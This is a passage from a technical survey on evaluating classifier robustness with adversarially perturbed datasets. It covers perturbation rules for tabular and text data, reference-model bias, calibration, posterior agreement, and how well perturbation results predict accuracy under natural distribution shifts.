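The tester should also state the resolution at which they measure perturbation size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an l_2 length of about 0.55 in a 32×32 colour image. The same study enlarged its images to 224×224 before classifying them, and the noise had a length of 2.6 at that resolution.

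### Tables with mixed features

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation puts a patient record on a common scale, but a perturbed record can still be impossible. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, work on model risk at a bank and give rules for avoiding this. Their perturbations are random, but the rules also suit perturbations aimed at a boundary:

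- Set one budget, as a share of each numeric feature's standard deviation.
- Return any value outside the observed range to the nearest end of that range.
- Round whole-number features to whole numbers.
- Leave categories such as sex or diagnosis code alone. If a test has to change them, use only combinations that occur in the training data.

Suppose the budget is 10% and the standard deviations are 20 mmHg for blood pressure, 0.5 mmol/L for potassium and 1.5 for the number of earlier admissions. Typical changes are then 2 mmHg, 0.05 mmol/L and 0.15 admissions. Rounding almost always cancels the change in admissions, so Prakash R and colleagues enlarge the noise for whole-number features.

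They also give the noise the same correlations as the data so that, for example, unemployment falls when inflation rises. Independent noise barely changes the correlations at small budgets, but it distorts them more as the budget grows.

An aimed search can respect correlations by measuring size as

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where Σ is the correlation matrix of the scaled features. If inflation and unemployment have a correlation of −0.8, raising one by a standard deviation and lowering the other by the same amount has a size of 1.05. Raising both has a size of 3.16. The ordinary l_2 norm gives 1.41 for each, so it allows the implausible change just as readily.

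*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that without such rules, FGSM moved records from Adult, a standard census dataset, visibly away from the original distribution. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, therefore reports the share of successful perturbations alongside four measures of how noticeable the changes are, including how far each record moved and how many of its features changed.

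### Text

Text has no l_p ball, because there is no small step from "benign" toward "malignant". A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a tester can run PGD on those numbers instead. But the result usually matches no word, so people can't read it to check whether the label still holds, and no user could type it.

Replacing each perturbed embedding with that of the nearest word produces readable text again. But word embeddings are far apart compared with the radius, so the replacement either restores the original word or moves the input much further than the radius allows.

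The radius also isn't comparable across models. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights that receive it leaves a model's predictions unchanged but doubles all the distances. A perturbed set of embeddings can therefore test how one model behaves after its first layer, but can't compare two models. To compare models, the tester has to edit the words themselves, ask people to check the labels, and stop using the norm to measure severity.

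### What to record

The dataset should include the original inputs, since several of the measurements below compare each original with its perturbed copy. A complete record for (3, 1), perturbed under l_2 with a target margin of −0.04 and stored to two decimal places, looks like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Original input and label | (3, 1), class A |
| Stored input | (2.04, −0.29) |
| Reference model | name and exact version of the weights |
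| Search | norm, radius, method, all settings, random seed |
| Size under l_1, l_2 and l_∞ | 2.25, 1.61, 1.29 |
| Margin before and after | 8, −0.04 |
| Prediction before and after | A, B |
| Crossed | yes |
| Label given by people | A, another class, unclear or not checked |

The tester should calculate the sizes, the final margin and the final prediction from the saved file.

### Choosing the reference model

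In the running example, model A gives class A a score of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. Suppose model B uses 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1. Both models give the input (3, 1) a score of 8, and the input is 1.6 from each model's boundary in l_2 distance. The shortest perturbation to A's boundary is (−0.96, −1.28), which changes B's score by −3.84 + 3.84 = 0. A dataset built by perturbing inputs toward one model's boundary would therefore make the other model look perfectly stable at this input.

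The main experiment by Phang and colleagues shows a similar bias in practice, although they filtered existing text instead of perturbing it. They used each of 18 pretrained language models in turn as the reference. For each one, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's representations, removed the examples these classifiers usually got right, and repeated this on the rest. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

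Stronger reference models generally produced sets that were harder for all the models tested. On MNLI, a task with three possible answers about how two sentences relate, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest reference model. Models did much worse when they came from the same pretrained network as the reference model.

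The models' ranking also changed from one reference to another, even when Phang and colleagues ignored these related pairs. Part of this may be noise, since scores on the hardest sets were between 35% and 45%. That is not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so a few examples could change a model's rank.

One remedy is to build a separate dataset for each model, so that no model benefits from a search aimed at another. Each result then estimates that model's worst-case accuracy. But the models no longer classify the same inputs, so the tester can't examine where they disagree. A search that fails on one model will also make that model look better.

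Another remedy is to aim the perturbations at a held-out model, so that all the models being compared receive identical data. The held-out model should have a different architecture from the models under test and shouldn't share a pretrained network with any of them, since Phang and colleagues found the penalty for related models too. A single held-out model can still resemble one competitor more than another, so using several and reporting each result is safer. Perturbations aimed at a held-out model also cause fewer errors than those aimed directly at the models under test, which makes real differences harder to detect. The results also don't bound any model's worst-case error.

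### Shared invariances

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, use a reference network in the opposite way. They look for changes that the reference network ignores, then check whether a second network ignores them too:

1. Take an image x and start from an image of random pixels, x′.
2. Use gradient descent to change x′ until the reference network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of x.
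3. Feed x and x′ to the second network.
4. Repeat this for many images and measure how similar the second network's two sets of representations are.

The resulting score, STIR, is 1 when the second network represents both sets identically, up to rotation and scale. Nanda and colleagues tested it with ResNet-18 networks and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They compared it with CKA, a standard measure of how similarly two networks represent ordinary images.

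| Reference network | Second network | CKA | STIR | Same prediction on x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 35% to 52% |
| adversarially trained | adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 89% to 90% |
| adversarially trained | ordinary | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
| ordinary | adversarially trained | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

The two ordinary networks differed only in their random starting weights. They seem almost identical on ordinary images, but many changes affect only one of them. This is another reason not to use a single ordinary network to define the test for all the others.

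The score also depends on how the search picks x′. When Nanda and colleagues chose images that the second network represented as differently as possible, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two adversarially trained networks.

The method doesn't require people to judge which changes are meaningless, but it can't replace a perturbed dataset. It starts each image x′ from random pixels and doesn't limit its distance from x, so x′ may not show the same object as x. The method is better suited to checking whether an updated model is still insensitive to the changes that didn't affect its predecessor.

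### Calibration

Accuracy treats a narrow error and a confident one alike. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

where n_k is the number of predictions in bin k, N is the total, and confidence_k is the bin's mean confidence.

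In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks are less well calibrated on inputs near the decision boundary. They used one network each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%. They estimated each test image's l_2 distance to the boundary with the Carlini–Wagner method, divided the images into ten equal groups by distance, and measured each group's calibration on the original images.

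Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The ECE was generally largest for the images nearest the boundary and close to 0 for the farthest. ImageNet was a partial exception because its nearest group was relatively well calibrated.

Measuring calibration on the perturbed images is less informative for the reference model. If the search moves every input across the boundary, accuracy is 0 and the ECE equals the mean confidence. A two-class model is about 50% confident just past its boundary, so a minimum-norm search gives an ECE of about 0.5 for any such model. PGD keeps raising the loss after an input crosses the boundary, which makes the wrong answers confident. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), PGD with a radius of only 0.02 produced an overconfidence score of 0.85, while uniform noise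 rarely produced such confident errors.

Calibration on perturbed inputs is more useful for comparing models that the search didn't target, or models under the same strong search. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) makes the second kind of comparison, reporting ECE and accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255.

Better calibration doesn't imply greater stability. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied the confidence that language models state in words. One way of asking for this confidence, designed to improve calibration, made the models less overconfident but more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

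### Posterior agreement

Posterior agreement compares a model's probabilities before and after the perturbation and needs no labels. Carvalho and colleagues calculate it as

PA = max over β ≥ 0 of the mean over inputs of log( K Σ_j p_j p′_j )

K is the number of classes, and p_j and p′_j are the probabilities of class j for the original and the perturbed input. The tester multiplies all the scores by β before calculating these probabilities. A large β makes the probabilities more extreme, which rewards matching predictions but penalises mismatches heavily. The result lies between 0 and log K.

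Agreement falls more when predictions change between two confident answers than between two uncertain ones, whereas a count of changed predictions treats both cases the same. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of predictions stay the same, with a margin of 4 before and after. If the margins of the other 10% go from 4 to −4, the best β gives an agreement of 0.37. If they go from 0.5 to −0.5, the agreement is 0.61. The maximum is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

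Carvalho and colleagues compared one undefended network with five defended ones on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using 1,000 steps of PGD at l_∞ radii from 2/255 to 32/255. Rankings by posterior agreement and by an accuracy-based measure were mostly alike, except for the undefended network. It looked robust by the accuracy-based measure, especially when the dataset contained few perturbed images, but consistently ranked low by posterior agreement. The undefended network was about as confident in its wrong answers as it had been in the right ones, whereas the most robust network became much less confident.

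On 10,000 ImageNet images, posterior agreement gave the same ranking whether a few or most of the images were perturbed. The accuracy-based measure gave that ranking only once about 80% were perturbed.

A model that gives every input the same answer gets a perfect posterior agreement score. Carvalho and colleagues regard this as correct, since no shift affects such a model, but it means that testers who use posterior agreement also need to report accuracy.

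### Consistency as a warning sign

A developer may also want to know, for each input, whether the prediction is likely to be wrong. The usual warning sign is low softmax confidence (the probability the model assigns to its predicted class). *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests whether it helps to change the input slightly and check whether the prediction stays the same.

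The study applies six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, weak noise, weak blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of changes that leave the prediction the same, and 1 minus the mean change in confidence.

The study compares the warning signs by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. When the task is to detect perturbed images, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen perturbed image.

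| Task | Softmax confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong, on original images | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Original or perturbed by PGD at 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Original or perturbed by PGD at 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Original or perturbed by PGD at 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The figures for original images come from four convolutional networks on each of four datasets, and the PGD figures come from 14 CIFAR-10 networks. On original images, the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute and did worse.

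The reason is that the margin already contains most of the information. For a prediction to change, the winning score's fall and a rival's rise must add up to at least the margin. Two changes that add up to m have a joint l_2 length of at least m/√2, so a prediction can change only if

margin ≤ √2 × (l_2 size of the change in the scores)

Among images with similar margins, wrong predictions moved hardly any further than correct ones. The size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of just 0.515, so the consistency score added little information beyond the margin.

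PGD breaks this pattern because it produces confident wrong answers, so softmax confidence does far worse than chance in the lower rows of the table. The movement of the network's internal representation under the same six changes was a better detector than consistency, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94. A search that also optimized for stable predictions under those changes reduced the consistency score's AUROC at 4/255 to 0.09, although only 6% of its perturbations changed the prediction.

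Consistency also helped with images corrupted by noise, where it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. But the developer needed labelled examples of similar noise to use this gain in a combined detector. A detector trained on the other corruption families gained only 0.002. Consistency scores are therefore worth computing mainly when a developer already knows that something has distorted the model's confidence.

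### Stability of explanations

Some developers explain a complex model by fitting a simple one, such as a short list of rules, that imitates it. The share of inputs on which the two agree is called fidelity. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measured how fidelity changes when the data change. They built explanations of a neural network on data from one group and tested them on another: defendants from a second state, students from a second school district and patients from a second county.

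| Explanation method | Bail | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

ROPE, Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, fits the explanation to the worst case over a set of perturbations bounded in both l_1 and l_∞ norm. Its fidelity fell much less than that of the other methods.

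Lakkaraju and colleagues measured stability directly in a separate experiment. They generated 5,000 synthetic records, made a second copy with a little Gaussian noise added, and explained the same model once with each copy. ROPE's two explanations were 18% to 21% more alike than those of the other methods.

The noise in that experiment was random. A tester who wants to use targeted perturbations instead should move inputs toward the decision boundary but not across it. If the prediction changes, the explanation ought to change too, so a difference between the explanations wouldn't show instability.

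### A worked report

In this invented example, a tester starts with 1,000 images, of which model A classifies 900 correctly. The tester perturbs those 900 at an l_∞ radius of 4/255, and the search moves 540 of them across the decision boundary, a crossing rate of 540/900 = 60%. The other 100 images, which model A already misclassified, stay unchanged, so accuracy on the full set is (900 − 540)/1,000 = 36%.

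The tester then runs model B on the same images and gets 78%. Before concluding that B is far more stable, the tester builds a second dataset aimed at B and a third aimed at an unrelated model, C:

| Dataset | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| original images | 90% | 88% |
| aimed at A | 36% | 78% |
| aimed at B | 79% | 35% |
| aimed at C | 77% | 75% |

B scores 35% on the dataset aimed at B, so its 42-point lead came from the choice of reference model. When each model is tested on the dataset aimed at it, A and B differ by one point, less than the sampling error of about two points. On the dataset aimed at C, they differ by two points, the same as on the original images.

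A fair report would state that the search moved about 60% of each model's correct images across that model's own boundary at 4/255, and that the test found no difference in stability between the models. It would include the whole table, the search settings, the label checks, and the same measurements at other radii. If it gave 78% as B's accuracy "under perturbation", it would also say that the perturbations targeted A.

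### A checklist for someone else's dataset

1. Load a sample of the files, subtract the originals and recalculate the sizes. If the originals are missing, nobody can verify the radius.
2. Run the reference model on the stored inputs. If its accuracy is higher than reported, rounding, compression or resizing may have undone some crossings.
3. Find out which inputs the creators left out. An accuracy of exactly 0% for the reference model often means that they kept only the crossings.
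4. Identify the reference model and any models related to it, and leave them out of rankings on this dataset.
5. Look for evidence that the search worked, such as results with more steps or a second method.
6. Check whether people relabelled a sample at the largest radius, including inputs that the models got right.
7. In tabular data, look for fractional counts, values outside the observed range and combinations that can't occur. For text, make sure the inputs consist of real words.
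8. Compare the claim with the design. An estimate of a model's worst-case error needs a search aimed at that model, while a ranking on shared data needs held-out reference models, preferably several.

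## Do the results predict behaviour under real shift?

A developer who builds a perturbed dataset usually wants to know how a model will perform in a new setting, such as another hospital. Researchers have studied three related questions separately: whether models that resist bounded perturbations also resist synthetic corruptions, whether they also resist natural shifts, and whether perturbed inputs resemble shifted ones. The answers can differ. For example, models might rank in the same order on perturbed images as on photographs from a new camera, even if the two sets of images look nothing alike.

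The main evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and comes from older image classifiers, so the exact numbers may not hold for current models.

### How clean accuracy distorts the comparison

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on the original test set. Perturbed accuracy here means its accuracy on inputs that a search has perturbed against that same model. A good classifier tends to beat a poor one on both, and also on data from a new source. Across models of mixed quality, perturbed accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can therefore rise together even if resisting perturbations doesn't help a model resist shift. Conversely, adversarial training can hide a real benefit of resisting perturbations, because it usually lowers clean accuracy while raising perturbed accuracy.

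Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example with two models. Under a shift, model 1 falls from 80% to 75% and model 2 from 90% to 76%. Model 2 is still slightly better on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points and model 1 lost only 5. To separate resistance to shift from general quality, they define

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(clean accuracy)

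Here β is the accuracy on the shifted data that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. A tester can estimate it as follows:

1. Measure many ordinary models on both the original and the shifted test set.
2. Convert each accuracy a to its logit, log(a/(1 − a)), and fit a straight line to the results. The logit keeps the predicted accuracies between 0 and 100%.
3. Read off the line's prediction for the model of interest, convert it back to an accuracy, and subtract it from the accuracy the model actually reached.

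Suppose ordinary models with a clean accuracy of 80% reach 68% on the shifted data, and those with 90% reach 79%. Model 1 then has an effective robustness of 7 points, and model 2 has −3 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. For example, a new training method might lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on clean data and from 68% to 62% on shifted data. If ordinary models with 70% clean accuracy reach only 57% on shifted data, the new model's effective robustness is 5 points, even though its accuracy on shifted data has fallen by 6 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and they want a useful method to improve both effective and relative robustness.

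Simpler corrections don't remove the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) divides average performance on shifted data by performance on the original distribution. For the two ordinary models above, this ratio is 68/80 = 0.85 and 79/90 = 0.88, so the more accurate model looks more robust even though both lie exactly on the baseline.

Effective robustness depends on a stable baseline, and some shifts don't have one. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets. On some pairs, clean and shifted accuracy rose together along a line. On others, models with nearly the same clean accuracy differed widely on the shifted data, every model failed on the shifted data, or the two accuracies had no visible relation.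 They never found a pair on which higher clean accuracy systematically went with lower shifted accuracy.

### Synthetic corruptions

Models that resist bounded perturbations often resist corruptions as well. Croce and colleagues tested the networks in the RobustBench collection on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes. Networks with higher perturbed accuracy tended to do better on the corrupted images, and those trained against l_2 perturbations improved most clearly. But networks with higher perturbed accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

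Wenzel and colleagues also found a high correlation between errors under l_2 perturbations and errors under 17 types of corruption. They conclude that perturbations are informative for a developer who cares about artificial corruptions. Ford and colleagues similarly linked errors under Gaussian noise to the distance to the boundary. But when Wenzel and colleagues looked for common factors behind all their measurements, a single factor covered errors on clean, perturbed and corrupted inputs, so some of the correlation probably again reflects the models' general quality.

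Results from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) show the effect of adjusting for clean accuracy. The researchers tested 55 ImageNet models, including networks they had trained against l_∞ perturbations of 4/255. The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-L, a large network. It also includes an ordinary ResNet-152, which has almost the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L.

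| Test set | ConvNeXt-L, ordinary | ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | ResNet-152, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 84.3 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet-C (15 corruptions) | 55.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 23.9 | 25.2 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 40.1 | 45.1 | 27.9 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and sculptures) | 53.5 | 59.4 | 40.5 |
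| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 74.2 | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| ObjectNet (household objects, unusual views) | 27.1 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for ImageNet-C, where 0 means as many errors as an old network called AlexNet and 100 means no errors.

Adversarial training lowers the ImageNet-C score from 55.4 to 40.7, but the resulting network still scores 10 points higher than the ResNet-152 with the same clean accuracy. The difference in architecture may explain part of this gap. ViT-B, a transformer, can be compared before and after adversarial training because its clean accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.4%. Its ImageNet-C score rose from 34.3 to 36.6.

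But a network can resist corruptions without resisting perturbations. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested CARD-Deck, which then ranked first in RobustBench for corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 96.5% on clean images and 83.5% on shifted ones, averaged over corruptions and natural shifts. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 got 83.4% and 64.6%. Under l_∞ perturbations of 8/255, CARD-Deck's accuracy was 1.0% and the ResNet-18's was 49.4%. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy under perturbation would have picked the network that was 19 points less accurate on shifted images.

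### Natural shifts

The evidence for natural shifts is much weaker. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings and used 78 ordinary models to fit a baseline relating accuracy under shift to clean accuracy. The baseline fit the results on ImageNetV2's new photographs almost perfectly, so clean accuracy alone predicted how well an ordinary model would do on them.

They then compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with effective robustness under PGD, at l_∞ radii of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and l_2 radii of 0.1 and 0.5. Excluding the ordinary models, the correlation was −0.05, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. For image corruptions it was 0.24. Once clean accuracy was known, accuracy under PGD therefore gave almost no information about accuracy on ImageNetV2.

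Part of the reason is that there was little effective robustness to predict. Among the more accurate models, the highest value on ImageNetV2 was about 2 points. Models that reached this level had usually been trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set, and extra data was the only intervention that helped with several natural shifts.

Wenzel and colleagues repeated the adjustment on a wider range of tasks:

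1. For each pair of datasets, fit a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted data from clean accuracy.
2. Subtract the prediction from each network's actual accuracy.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between what is left and the network's perturbed error, and average it over the pairs.

Perturbed error predicted shifted accuracy before the adjustment, but added little or nothing to the prediction afterwards. Accuracy on a different naturally shifted dataset was the best predictor tested, and it stayed useful after the adjustment. A developer with records from even one other hospital should therefore test on those before building a perturbed dataset.

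Croce and colleagues' results look more favourable at first. In RobustBench, networks with higher perturbed accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and on CINIC-10, which takes images from another source. But these networks often had higher clean accuracy too. Li and colleagues analysed 706 models, most of them in three groups defined by dataset and training norm, and found no evident correlation between perturbed accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ordinary accuracy on shifted versions of it. For ImageNet the correlation was weak. Four of their CIFAR-10 networks show why:

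| Training method | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 93.6% | 64.7% | 77.2% |
| DDPM | 88.7% | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| FAT | 84.5% | 53.6% | 65.9% |
| FBF | 83.3% | 43.3% | 64.9% |

DyART and DDPM have similar perturbed accuracy but differ by almost 7 points in accuracy on the shifted data. FAT and FBF differ by 10 points in perturbed accuracy but by only 1 point on the shifted data. In both pairs, the shifted accuracy follows the clean accuracy.

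The same pattern appears in Liu and colleagues' figures for 19 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on ObjectNet, but clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.97 and takes far less compute to measure. With clean accuracy held fixed, the correlation between AutoAttack and ObjectNet accuracy is about 0.5, but that estimate is very uncertain because there are so few networks and many share an architecture.

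#### Natural shifts where the perturbations are more informative

Two kinds of natural shift are partial exceptions. The first is variation between nearby video frames. Taori and colleagues took short stretches of video in which the frames look alike to people, and scored each model on the frame it handled worst within a 20-frame neighbourhood. This is close to a norm-bounded test, which also looks for the worst case among small changes that keep the label. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other.

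But their relative robustness was negative. Among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy from one frame to the next, but they started too low to match the ordinary networks on the worst frames.

The other exception is a change of style. In the table of ImageNet models, adversarial training improved ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches, even without adjusting for clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that a network trained with PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

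Liu and colleagues offer an explanation. They removed fine detail from each image until a network could barely classify it, and found that adversarially trained networks needed less detail than ordinary ones. These networks seem to rely more on overall shape, which survives in a drawing. An unusual viewpoint changes the shape, and on ObjectNet, which includes such viewpoints, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L did slightly worse than the ResNet-152 with equal clean accuracy.

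Results on a naturally collected test set can also depend heavily on the model used to select its images. ImageNet-A contains only downloaded photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

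#### Perturbing the shifted data as well

Perturbed accuracy on the original data predicts perturbed accuracy on shifted data fairly well. Li and colleagues ran the search on both the original and the shifted images. For most shifts, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained more than 90% of the variation between models. Wenzel and colleagues also found that perturbed error carried over to shifted data better than any of their other measures.

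This matters to a developer who expects both data from a new hospital and attacks, but perturbed accuracy still drops under shift. The average fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against l_∞ perturbations and by 27 for ImageNet networks. If the linear trend continued, even an ImageNet network with 100% perturbed accuracy on the original images would reach only 43% on the shifted ones.

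The prediction can also fail badly for a single model. One network, trained with a method called HAT, lost 46 points of perturbed accuracy when Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, compared with an average loss of 9. Fog, contrast changes and ImageNet-A also followed the trend less closely than most shifts.

### Spurious features and the norm used in training

Adversarial training can make a model worse under natural shift by increasing its reliance on spurious features, such as the background of a photograph. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show how this happens in linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. They prove that the expected squared error under the worst perturbation of size ε is

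σ² + 2cεσ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

Here θ is the list of weights, σ² is the squared error without perturbation, c is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm. Training against perturbations therefore favours weights with a small dual norm as well as a small error without perturbation.

Suppose the target equals a core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature, and both have a variance of 1. One model uses only the core feature, with a weight of 1. Another gives both features a weight of 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the worst-case errors are:

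| Norm of the perturbation | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| l_2 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| l_∞ | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| l_∞, spurious feature on three times the scale | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Under l_1 and l_2, using both features helps because the perturbation has to divide its size between them. Under l_∞, it can change both by the full amount, so using the second feature doesn't help in this way. If the spurious feature has three times the scale, it can have the same effect with a third of the weight, so using it helps under l_∞ too. Wang and colleagues' two-stage study, described under the choice of norm, also found that l_2 and l_∞ can have opposite effects.

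This reliance increases error when the two features become unrelated. Without perturbations, the squared error of the model that uses both features rises from 0.06 in the original data to 0.51, while the core-only model's error stays at 0.01.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 image networks trained against l_2 or l_∞ perturbations, using five benchmarks that include ObjectNet and Waterbirds. The adversarially trained networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained networks did, and the effect was stronger with l_2 training. This may help explain why adversarial training looks better on ImageNet-C than on ObjectNet. The noise and blur in ImageNet-C leave an object in its usual surroundings, whereas ObjectNet's photographers placed objects against random backgrounds.

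A more troubling finding for the stand-in is that networks trained with a stronger spurious correlation had higher accuracy under perturbation when the test data kept that correlation. A perturbed dataset keeps the backgrounds of the original test set, so a model can score higher by relying on them more, and then do worse wherever the backgrounds change.

### Language models

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar correlation in text. They tested three models in their original form and with two methods meant to improve robustness. One cleans up suspicious input before the model answers, and the other rewrites the input to resemble familiar examples. For each model, they compared scores on two benchmarks of altered text with scores on product reviews and medical cases.

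The correlation was about zero for Llama2-7b, negative for Llama2-13b and positive for Mixtral-8x7b. Yang and colleagues suggest that model size and design may explain the difference, but the study is too small to support this. Each correlation compares only three treatments of one model, although each treatment contributes several scores. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about half the time.

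The test sets were also small, with 300 product reviews and 100 medical cases. With 100 cases, the standard error of an accuracy can reach 5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues assumed that the reviews and cases differed from the models' training data. The altered text contained misspellings, synonyms and rephrased prompts, so the study provides little evidence about norm-bounded perturbations in particular.

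### Whether perturbed inputs resemble shifted ones

*USAD*, the 2026 study mentioned in the introduction, compared CIFAR-10.1 with CIFAR-10 images perturbed by PGD. Its test separated the two almost perfectly, so PGD images do not realistically imitate the natural shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1.

The separation also removes one possible argument for the stand-in. If no detector could tell two datasets apart better than chance, every classifier would have the same error rate on both. More generally, the error rates can differ by at most half the distance defined in the introduction. If the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time, the distance is 1.96 and the limit is 98 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

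But a detector could tell the two datasets apart even if results on one predicted results on the other. If every CIFAR-10.1 image had a grey pixel in one corner, a detector could separate the datasets perfectly, and a classifier's errors might barely change. *USAD* also compares only one mild natural shift with one kind of search. The correlation studies test prediction more directly, and their results are a stronger reason for doubt.

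### The case for the method and the case against it

The best argument for a perturbed dataset is that its errors are real errors of the model under test, provided that the labels still hold and the search was run against that model. By the ∞-Wasserstein equality, the measured error rate is a lower bound on the highest error rate that a shift within the radius can cause. If the search moves 30% of inputs across the boundary at a radius well within the instrument's tolerance, the developer has learned that small changes can cause many errors, however well or poorly the measured error rate correlates with error on ObjectNet.

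The developer can also vary the severity of a perturbed dataset. ImageNetV2 gives one accuracy for one shift of unknown size, whereas varying the perturbation radius gives a curve of accuracy against radius, which shows where one model overtakes another. And the developer can build the perturbed dataset from existing labelled data before the new hospital opens.

Real shifts aren't aimed at the decision boundary. Scher and Trügler (2022) make this point about accidental perturbations, and argue that the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction isn't a valid measure of robustness to them. They propose modelling the perturbations expected in each application and estimating the probability that one of them changes the prediction.

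In the linear example, the risk at a given boundary distance depends on which coordinate varies. The input (3, 1) has a score of 8 and is 1.6 from the boundary. If only x₁ varies, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, it has to fall by 8/3 = 2.67 to reach the boundary, which happens about 0.4% of the time. If only x₂ varies, with the same error distribution, it has to fall by 2, which happens about 2.3% of the time, or six times as often. Directional perturbation risk doesn't solve this, because it samples around the direction the search found rather than from the errors of a particular instrument.

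The results also extend poorly to small changes that no l_p norm describes well. Li and colleagues found that resistance to l_p perturbations had little relation to resistance to slight warping of the image or to changes bounded by a learned measure of visual similarity. It did predict resistance to changes in colour. It also predicted resistance at other radii and under other l_p norms, where linear fits explained more than 70% of the variation. Li and colleagues fitted each line to networks trained against the same norm. The rankings discussed in the section on the choice of norm mixed networks trained against different norms, which may explain why the l_2 and l_∞ rankings there had near-zero correlation.

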